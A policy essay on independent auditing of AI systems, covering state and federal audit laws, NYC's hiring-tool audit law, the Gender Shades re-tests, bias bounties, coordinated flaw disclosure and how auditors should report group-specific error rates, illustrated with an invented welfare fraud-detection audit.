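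The state can adopt regulations under AB 1405, and it should use them to confirm that testing a product through its outputs, without the company's involvement, doesn't require registration. Otherwise, a company that wanted to discourage a critical study could accuse the testers of unregistered auditing, in addition to the legal threats they already face.

### The White House accord and the federal draft

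On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

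OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). On this timetable, the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are due.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm reviewing controls it helped design, which AB 1405 would forbid in a covered audit. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if the accord required accreditation. But the complaint could be right even if accreditation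 isn't the right remedy. Readers of the first audit reports will need to know how each company chose its auditor.

The federal draft from Obernolte and Trahan is much more specific. It would require large developers of advanced AI to hire a licensed IVO within a year and undergo audits every six months. CAISI, the government centre that tests advanced AI, would license IVOs, set rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding. CAISI would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

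CAISI could also order an extra audit to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which is the nearest American equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks. But the developer would still choose the auditor from the licensed organisations, and the draft doesn't require a different one for the extra audit, so an auditor could end up checking its own work.

The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits if a model they audited caused a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would agree to audit a product that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But immunity lowers *L* in the inequality, so more of the deterrent has to come from the threat of losing the licence. The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Like the Illinois act, they cover only catastrophic risk.

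### Assigning auditors through a clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. Congress would create a neutral federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign the auditors, so developers would have no say in who audited them.

Companies can choose whether to join the clearinghouse, whereas the plants in Gujarat had to be audited. This is a weakness because the companies with the most to hide have the best reason to stay out, unless customers or insurers insist on an audit from the clearinghouse.

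Other proposals would also keep companies from paying their auditors directly, but would do less to change how auditors are assigned. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a fund with clear criteria for assessors, such as a record in red teaming and good internal security. The fund's structure would help with the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool their money. Anthropic has also called for government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature.

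| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main check on leniency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat reform | Random assignment | A central pool | Random back-checks and, later, pay for accuracy |
| California's two laws | The company | Usually the company | Conflict rules, complaints and loss of registration or designation |
| White House accord | The company | The company | A board committee that oversees the findings |
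| Federal draft | The developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer | Loss of licence and extra audits on CAISI's order |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Accreditation and neutral assignment |

Paying auditors from a pooled fund doesn't remove every conflict of interest. If a few large developers supply most of the money, an auditor no longer has to please any one of them but still has a reason to avoid upsetting them as a group. Compulsory fees at a fixed rate would be safer than voluntary contributions, because companies couldn't reduce their payments after a harsh report.

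### Industry's objections

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out several objections by business groups to California's bills. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to be certified, independent, bound to confidentiality and liable for misconduct.

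Much of this is reasonable, but it is as much an argument for regulating auditors as against requiring audits. AB 1405's conduct rules address part of it, but the bill requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Statistical methods for measuring a hiring screen's error rates already exist, but there is no decision yet about which gaps between groups are too large.

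The Chamber of Commerce also objected that the seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813 couldn't have enough expertise to set standards for everything from health care to transport. The final law drops the commission and has a state agency consult working groups that include AI engineers and safety experts.

TechNet's concern about a patchwork of state rules is harder to dismiss, since Ohio and Connecticut have been pursuing different frameworks. SB 813 directs the state to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes. That should limit duplication, but other states could still set different requirements.

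Desai also raises the objection of cost, since a small company may be unable to afford an audit that a large developer could easily pay for. For group-specific errors, the number of people affected would be a better guide to how thorough an audit should be than the size of the company, because a small vendor's hiring software may screen millions of applicants.

By July 2026, California's legislature had considered several requirements for independent AI audits but enacted none, according to the committee. It removed one from its 2025 law on advanced AI. AB 1018, which would require audits of systems that make consequential decisions about people, was still pending. California has so far written more rules about who may conduct audits than about who needs one. Illinois has made audits compulsory for the largest developers.

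### Depending on a company's goodwill

An evaluator who takes no fee may still need the company's permission to return. METR took no fee for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, but it used free API credit from OpenAI. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, adds that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR therefore relied on OpenAI, the company under investigation, for its evidence and the tools to analyze it.

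The inequality applies here too, with future access in place of future fees. An accounting firm with 200 clients can lose one and keep most of its work, but an evaluator of the most advanced AI has only a handful of companies to study, so losing one could end a large part of its work. An unpaid evaluator can therefore depend more on a company than a well-paid auditor does. An academic whose research relies on one bank's lending records is in a similar position, particularly if students need the data to finish their degrees.

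An auditor's dependence on a developer for free credit or revocable access rarely appears in a list of financial interests. SB 813 rules out "operational or management dependence" but doesn't say whether either counts. California could settle this when it writes its criteria, and should at least require independent verification organizations to disclose both.

The most direct remedy is a legal right of access. Under the federal draft, a developer that refused an auditor access to the necessary records, staff and systems would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Where no such right exists, an evaluator can ask for a fixed period of access that the company can't cut short because of an unwelcome finding. A central fund could buy API credit at the normal price so that evaluators don't have to accept it as a gift.

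Companies could also give several evaluators the same access and let them report separately. If one softened its findings to stay on good terms with the company, the others' reports might reveal it. This would work as a rough back-check even where no regulator does one, as long as the company doesn't choose only evaluators who want to be invited back.

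## What makes companies accept tests and fix what they find

An independent auditor can find a fault, but usually only the company can fix it. Some companies do so because a published finding embarrasses them. Others act only when the law requires it or a customer or insurer presses them. The evidence is strongest for the effect of publicity, but it comes from only a few companies.

### Publicity and the Gender Shades re-test

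*Gender Shades* named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in early 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the three companies' products again in August 2018 on the same portraits of politicians. They also tested products from Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on everyone, 2018 |
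| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's rate was still close to IBM's and Face++'s rates from a year earlier.

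This suggests that naming companies works, but five companies are too few to prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates may have been falling too. The named companies may also have been working on improvements before the study came out. IBM's error rate was only 5.5 percentage points below Kairos's, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 271 women.

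The re-test also can't show whether the gains held for other photos. A company could do better by training on similar official portraits and still make many mistakes on dim or blurred pictures. To find out, testers would need photos that the companies hadn't seen. Better guesses about people's sex also wouldn't mean that a company's face-matching software had improved. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits".

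A developer's fix also helps nobody until deployers install it, as with the outdated Cognitec software that British police were using.

Publicity probably works less well on companies that sell hiring software. Outsiders can rarely test the software, so they have few findings to publish. Its customers are employers, who aren't harmed when it wrongly rejects an applicant. The applicant can't switch to another product, because the employer chooses which one to use.

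### New York City's hiring law

Where publicity puts little pressure on companies, the law could require testing. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

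The auditor must be independent and must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the ratios compare how often each group scores highly. Neither kind of ratio measures how many suitable people the tool rejects. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can comply by publishing that fact, but may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

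Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers counted 13 notices and 18 audit reports, including two reports that turned up when they wrote to employers. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about low-paid work. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

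A later search by Gerchick, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) found more. They analysed 116 audits, every one they knew to be public by early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, and they described great difficulty in finding and archiving the audits.

### Why a missing audit proves little

The low numbers don't show that most employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

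Suppose two employers rent the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and work experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit.

An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can confirm compliance but not noncompliance. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

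The compliance rate depends heavily on how many of the 373 silent employers in the sample needed an audit. If only 20 did, 18 of 38 employers complied, or 47%. If 300 did, the rate was 18 of 318, or 6%. The researchers' evidence is consistent with both rates.

The published audits are also unlikely to be typical. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

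Even the published reports have gaps. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. Small samples give unreliable ratios, but the city could require auditors to combine several years of data instead of omitting the group.

### Enforcement

New York City relied on complaints to find violations. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection testified that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". But applicants who don't know that software scored them have no reason to complain.

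The State Comptroller, New York's chief financial auditor, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department, so members of the public who called may not have got through either. The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

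The department's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools. Unlike any published document, a demonstration could show how much weight a score carries.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department has a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools now. Levine's plans for AI emphasize enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The department also has new work on pricing, subscriptions and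 chatbots, so it may have less time for hiring audits.

### Illinois and other legal duties

Illinois's 2026 law on advanced AI is much clearer about whom it covers. Its audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Levi and colleagues explain that these companies must also file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027. If a company that has filed a statement publishes no audit after the duty begins in 2028, outsiders will be able to tell that something is wrong.

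Illinois's penalties are also larger than New York City's. A developer that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while New York City's maximum is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. The Illinois audit report must describe any material departures from the law and recommend improvements. According to the bill's text on the Illinois General Assembly's site, the developer may redact the published version but must describe in general terms what kind of material it removed and why.

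But the Illinois audits cover only catastrophic risk. New York's law covers hiring, which is more useful to a rejected job applicant, though its requirement is harder to enforce. A better hiring law would cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however little weight the employer gives it. It would also require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such software.

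No law in force appears to require routine outside tests of whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. Local Law 144 comes closest, but it requires measuring selection rates rather than error rates. Changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 ban discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice that they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), but they don't require testing. California's two new laws regulate auditors, and Virginia's directs a legislative commission to study how to license them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of hiring and credit software generally check their own compliance, although regulators can step in.

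### Paying people to find bias

A bias bounty pays outsiders who find a bias, much as companies have long paid people who report security holes. Twitter ran the best-known one in 2021. It released its code for cropping users' photos and offered five prizes of $500 to $3,500, totalling $7,000. The winner, a graduate student, gradually altered computer-generated faces and showed that the program favoured those that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair or in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic.

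Contestants found problems that a comparison by race and sex would have missed, and the contest was cheap to run. But Twitter had already begun to phase out automatic cropping, so it had little to lose by accepting the results. It laid off most of the team behind the contest in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. Others have continued the idea. In 2024, the US Defense Department offered $24,000 in prizes for finding bias in language models. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has published a report on applying lessons from computer security to bias bounties.

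A reward for finding a bias is harder to set than one for finding a security hole. Suppose one tester finds that a hiring screen rejects suitable wheelchair users 40 percentage points more often than other suitable applicants, and 50 suitable wheelchair users apply each year. Another finds a two-point gap for women, and 100,000 suitable women apply each year. The first fault causes about 20 extra wrongful rejections a year and the second about 2,000. Paying by the number of people harmed will lead testers to focus on large groups, but paying by the size of the gap will reward tests on small samples, where large gaps often arise by chance.

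Testers also can't easily tell how many people a fault affects, because the company holds the usage figures. Two reports may describe the same fault, such as a bias against older applicants that one tester finds through graduation dates and another through old-fashioned first names. Twitter's judges used a scoring guide based on the type of harm, its severity and how many people it affected, but somebody still had to decide how to weigh a crop that demeans someone against one that leaves someone out.

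The prizes rarely cover the cost of serious statistical work. At one cent per answer, the queries for the 2024 test of names on GPT-4 would have cost nearly half of Twitter's top prize. A company could pay testers' costs in advance and reserve the prizes for findings that a second team confirms on new data. More people could then take part than in a contest that pays only the winners.

### When a finding can be used in court

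Companies often object that testing creates evidence against them. An employer that finds a gap and keeps using the tool makes a plaintiff's case easier. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* confirms that data from a bias audit could support a disparate impact claim. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a bad result but not to act on it.

A made-up example shows why an employer might not publish a bad audit. Suppose publishing it raises the employer's chance of losing a $3 million lawsuit from 1% to 5%, which adds $120,000 in expected costs. If the employer publishes nothing, it risks a $547,500 fine, but with a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is about $27,000. The city would have to catch more than about 22% of such employers before publishing became cheaper.

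The objection is much weaker as an argument against testing at all. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof that the employer knew about the gap, and JD Supra warns that using a hiring tool without a proactive audit also carries risks. An employer that tests early can replace a bad tool before it rejects more people. Some employers will test privately. DLA Piper suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which keeps the advice confidential. That may lead employers to fix their tools, but the public won't be able to check the fixes.

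Liability gives companies a reason to test only if somebody is likely to sue. Burrows, who formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking disparate impact protection. Workers can still bring their own cases, but the government is less likely to help them. If lawsuits become rarer, employers will risk less by publishing an unfavorable audit, but they will also have less reason to look for faults.

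Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of finding a fault. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination can keep the results from regulators and from applicants who sue, if it acts to correct any likely violation. The privilege covers tests that create new information, such as sending matched pairs of people to ask for a loan. It doesn't cover an analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would usually calculate error rates. The privilege encourages lenders to fix problems privately, but it discourages disclosure because a lender loses it by publishing the results.

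Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through testing, including red teaming. But the law prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional, and disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent, so most errors that affect particular groups fall outside it.

The best arrangement would protect a company that tests its system, fixes the fault and lets an outsider confirm the repair. The test report should not be usable as evidence against the company, and the company should perhaps be spared extra penalties, but it should remain liable for any harm. An applicant whom the system wrongly rejected before the repair should still be able to claim compensation using other evidence.

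### Insurers and buyers

An insurer that covers discrimination claims has reason to want tests because they can reduce the claims it pays. Suppose an employer has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim, an expected loss of $100,000. If a $20,000 test and the repairs that follow halve that chance, the insurer saves an average of $50,000 a year and could pay for the test out of the savings. It could also refuse to renew the policy of an employer that ignored the result.

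But the incentive covers only errors that lead to claims. If rejected applicants never learn that the software made a mistake, they don't sue, and the insurer saves nothing by preventing it. Insurers also need tests that predict claims reliably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. This difficulty matters less for a hiring screen with good outcome records than for a general-purpose chatbot.

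Large buyers can act sooner because they can set conditions before they sign a contract. A hospital or police force can demand error rates for each group, permission for outside tests, and a deadline for fixing any gap above a stated size. Buyers of face-recognition software can also choose a supplier with smaller gaps between groups, since these gaps differ greatly between suppliers.

But a buyer may prefer the faulty version. British police forces, for example, complained that the corrected version gave them fewer potential suspects. An employer might similarly accept a screening tool that wrongly rejects good applicants if enough others remain to fill its jobs. Purchasing rules work best when someone who answers to the affected people writes them, as when a city council sets the rules for its police force.

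### Passed audits as cover

A company can also use a passed audit to deflect complaints. An employer with an impact ratio of 1.0 can advertise that it passed a bias audit, even if its screen wrongly rejects many suitable women or marks down older applicants.

Shared audits can hide one employer's poor result. New York lets employers that rent the same tool pool their data, as long as each contributes its own. Suppose 11 employers each screen 100 men and 100 women, and each selects 50 of the men. Ten of them select 45 women, which is a ratio of women to men of 0.9. The eleventh uses a stricter cut-off for a technical test and selects only 30 women, a ratio of 0.6. Together they select 480 women and 550 men, a ratio of 0.87. The eleventh employer can publish that pooled figure, and its female applicants can't tell from it that they fared much worse.

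A weak audit does the most damage when it also gives the company legal protection. California dropped its plan for such protection, so courts there can still ask what the auditor examined. Courts and regulators elsewhere should treat an audit as evidence only about the version, groups and kind of error it tested. An employer that relies on an audit that pools data from several employers should have to publish its own figures alongside the pooled results.

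## Reporting the results

Readers can judge an audit only if its report describes what the auditors tested and how. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

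A report on group-specific errors should also state how the testers identified each person's group, what threshold the system used, how many people each rate is based on, and how many comparisons the testers tried. It should include an interval for the gap between two groups' rates, because the groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the gap is real.

### A model report

Suppose a county uses a program to choose welfare claims for fraud investigation. A university team checks whether it wrongly flags people who need an interpreter. The team's report could be as short as this:

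| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Fraud-check program, version 4.1, with the county's own settings |
| Dates | Claims scored from 2 March to 29 May 2026; the county installed version 4.2 on 15 June |
| Access | Scores and claim files in a secure room, but not the model |
| Funding | A university grant; the county paid nothing and could not change the conclusions |
| Sample | 2,400 claims chosen at random |
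| Right answers | Two caseworkers reviewed each claim in full without seeing its score |
| Groups | Claimants who asked for an interpreter on the claim form, and everyone else |
| Threshold | The program flags claims that score 70 or more out of 100 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | Interpreter: 48 of 400 (12%, interval 9% to 16%). Others: 90 of 1,800 (5%, interval 4% to 6%). Gap: 7 points, interval 4 to 10 |
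| Fraudulent claims missed | Interpreter: 13 of 36 (36%). Others: 57 of 164 (35%). Too few to compare, since the interval for the gap runs from −16 to +19 points |
| Comparisons tried | Eight, all planned: both error rates by interpreter, sex, age and disability. Only the gap in wrongful flags by interpreter remained significant after correction |
| Not tested | Version 4.2, combinations of groups, and how many mistakes investigators later correct |

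If the team published only "12% against 5%", readers couldn't tell this result from one based on 3 of 25 claimants and 5 of 100. With counts that small, the interval for the gap would run from about −6 to +20 percentage points, so there might be no gap at all. Publishing only the number of people wrongly flagged would also mislead readers. Nearly two-thirds of them (90 of 138) didn't need an interpreter, which could make readers think the program wrongly flags that group at a higher rate, when its rate for them is lower.

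A report that leaves out the threshold can hide a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose that at a threshold of 85 the program would wrongly flag 6 of the 400 claimants who need an interpreter (1.5%) and 22 of the other 1,800 (1.2%). The vendor could test at 85 and truthfully report a gap of 0.3 percentage points, even though the gap is 7 points at the lower threshold the county uses. A higher threshold also misses more fraud, so testers should report the rates of both wrongful flags and missed fraud at the threshold in use, and ideally at a few others.

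### Audit cards

Few evaluators disclose as much about their access and funding as this invented team. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist that evaluators can attach to their results or work into an existing report. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Auditors should also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations throughout.

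The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI, some by developers and some by outsiders. They gave each item 0 if the report left it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any information on integrity, and it mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the AI, not the auditors. None of the 20 gave criteria for when its findings would be out of date.

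These scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that stated there was no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks for that item. The gaps stem partly from official guidance. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for reporting on integrity and two for reporting on access.

### The assurance report

An audit card helps readers decide how far to trust an audit. The template in Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, instead grades the AI system and the organisation behind it. Assessors interview people from senior managers to those the system affects, collect data and documents, and grade about 40 topics from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading). Each topic gets one grade for the process and another for the outcome. The assessors then rate each stage of the system's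 life, from the original idea to monitoring:

- 1 means the assessors had too little access to judge.
- 2 means the system falls short of baseline expectations.
- 3 means it meets the baseline but not best practice.
- 4 means it meets best practice.

The overall rating is the lowest rating that any stage receives, and a single lagging topic limits a stage to a rating of 2. This prevents high ratings elsewhere from hiding a serious weakness. The report ends with recommended improvements.

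The researchers tried the framework on a company's document-tagging tool, which was no longer in use, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, which was still being tested. They interviewed 11 people involved with the two systems and six outside experts. They learned that the company had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and had not adequately consulted the staff who were supposed to use it. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

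The experts generally thought the framework was comprehensive and usable, although one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. The trials are weak evidence that the template can reveal errors, because the researchers didn't collect either system's data or performance results or interview the people it affected. The template's summary has no line for error rates by group, so the county could get high ratings for documentation and monitoring while readers still wouldn't know how many honest claimants its program flags. Testers should attach the counts to either kind of report.

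### Flaw reports

A flaw report is meant for the people who can fix the flaw. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) reports that testers tend to either email the developer and hear nothing more or complain on social media. It summarises a proposal from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* for a standard report form and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would track known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them.

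Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present an online reporting tool in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most forms collect the model's name and none of these details.

The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could somebody exploit it deliberately? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, it shows only the fields that suit the case, up to about 30. The welfare team could fill in the main ones like this:

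| Field | Required? | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporter | Yes | The team's contact address |
| System | Yes | Fraud-check program, version 4.1 |
| Type of flaw | Yes | Has already caused harm, with no attacker involved |
| Description | Yes | Wrongly flags 12% of honest claimants who need an interpreter and 5% of others, at a threshold of 70 |
| Impact | Yes | Unjustified investigations, with financial and psychological harm |
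| Date | Yes | Date of the report |
| Steps to reproduce | No | How the team drew and reviewed the sample |
| Statistical evidence | No | Counts, intervals and the eight comparisons |
| People affected | No | Welfare claimants who need an interpreter |
| Location | No | The county |
| Policy violated | No | The county's equality policy |
| Evidence files | No | Tables of totals, without claim files |
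| Publication plans | No | The date of the public report |

The statistical evidence is optional, although a company can hardly judge a group-specific error without it. Bias testers should treat that field as compulsory.

Several companies may share a fault because they use the same model or similar training data. When a reporter names a model, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to its developer and any relevant security bodies and incident databases. The reporter chooses the recipients, and the tool sends them all the same report. The list doesn't appear to include deployers, so the welfare team would have to contact the county directly, along with any other counties that use the program. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Counties could subscribe to tags for the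 software they rent.

### One failure or a pattern

A flaw report needs enough evidence to show that a failure is systematic. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested a language model called OLMo and filed 200 flaw reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the judges sent most reports back at the first review, most often because the reports showed a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. The judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. One participant, frustrated at first by the rejections, learned to collect stronger evidence and earned $2,350.

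The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't mislead the judges by submitting only the failures. Bias testers should likewise keep a full log and offer it to the company.

### Whether to wait before publishing

Under coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, a tester reports a fault to the company privately, gives it time to fix the fault, and then publishes. The 2024 safe harbor proposal suggested 90 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports security holes to software companies, allows 120 days, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in security research.

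Buolamwini and Gebru followed a similar procedure for *Gender Shades*. They sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 19 December 2017 without naming the companies in it, and the results became public 52 days later. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190, so only IBM would have released one within a 90-day wait.

The case for delaying publication is strongest when a report would help someone do harm. Criminals can exploit a security hole as soon as they learn of it, and they can exploit some biases too. If a report reveals that a certain phrase lowers a claim's fraud score, fraudsters will start using the phrase. A delay also gives the company time to find mistakes in the report, which matters because a false accusation of bias could put people off a system that treats them fairly.

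But most biases do harm without anyone exploiting them. Suppose the county handles 1,000 honest claims a month from people who need an interpreter. A gap of seven percentage points would mean about 70 extra wrongful flags each month, or 210 during a 90-day wait. Claimants who don't know about the fault can't use it to challenge a decision, and their deadline to appeal may pass. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the vendor deserves a chance to fix a bias, but that members of the affected group also need to know about it so they can change how they use the system.

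Ninety days of silence is too long when a bias is harming people now. Two weeks should usually be enough for a company to check the facts. Testers can then publish the finding, with advice on how to challenge a decision, and withhold any details that would help fraudsters. A longer wait is reasonable if the company suspends the system or has somebody recheck every flag. Testers should also tell the regulator at the start. The ICO learned of the problem with British police face search only a week before publication.

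### The company's right of reply

Testers should show the company a draft, correct any factual errors and publish the company's response alongside the findings. A company that paid for the test or granted access may have a contract that gives it more control. Without such a contract, it shouldn't be able to remove a finding or delay publication by not responding.

The company may reply that the sample was unrepresentative, and often only the company has the data to show whether it was. Cattell and colleagues would let the tester appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the company's confidential data without making it public. The company may also reply that it never promised equal error rates. Their proposal handles this reply poorly because it defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the system's documented purpose and limits, so a company could escape criticism by promising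 very little. A panel should therefore count unlawful discrimination as a flaw whatever the documentation promises.

If the company says it has already fixed the fault, the testers should report this as the company's claim until somebody has checked it.

### When a small group could identify a person

Detailed results can reveal private facts. If only one claimant in the sample speaks Tigrinya, that person's neighbours can learn about the investigation from a table that gives "1 of 1 wrongly flagged" for Tigrinya speakers. Leaving out the row may not help, because readers can subtract the other rows from the total. Testers may have to leave out a second row, combine several years of data or merge groups.

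Merging groups protects people's privacy but can hide the worst errors. Suppose the interpreter group included 20 Somali speakers, and 10 of them were among the 48 people wrongly flagged. The program would have wrongly flagged half of the Somali speakers, but the published figure of 12% for the whole group would not show this. ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. The team could therefore give the figures for Somali speakers to the regulator in confidence, and tell the public that it had withheld some results and why.

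### Telling the people affected

A public report won't reach most of the people the system made errors about. The deployer should write to them, because it usually has their addresses and outside testers rarely do.

In the welfare example, the caseworkers identified the 138 honest claimants in the sample whom the program had flagged, so the county can clear them immediately. Outside the sample, nobody knows which flags were wrong. The county should therefore write to everyone version 4.1 flagged, explain that the flag may be a mistake, and offer a review by a person. It should reopen appeals where the deadline has passed. It should send the letters in each claimant's own language, since the people most at risk are those who asked for an interpreter.

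### Testing again after a fix

A re-test should use the same groups, method and threshold as the original, or the results won't be comparable. It should also measure how often the system misses fraud, because the county could nearly close the gap in wrongful flags by raising the threshold to 85, but it would then miss more fraud.

The company shouldn't see the test cases in advance, and ISED recommends keeping part of any test set private so that developers can't train on it. None of the companies had received the set of photographs before the 2018 re-test of *Gender Shades*.

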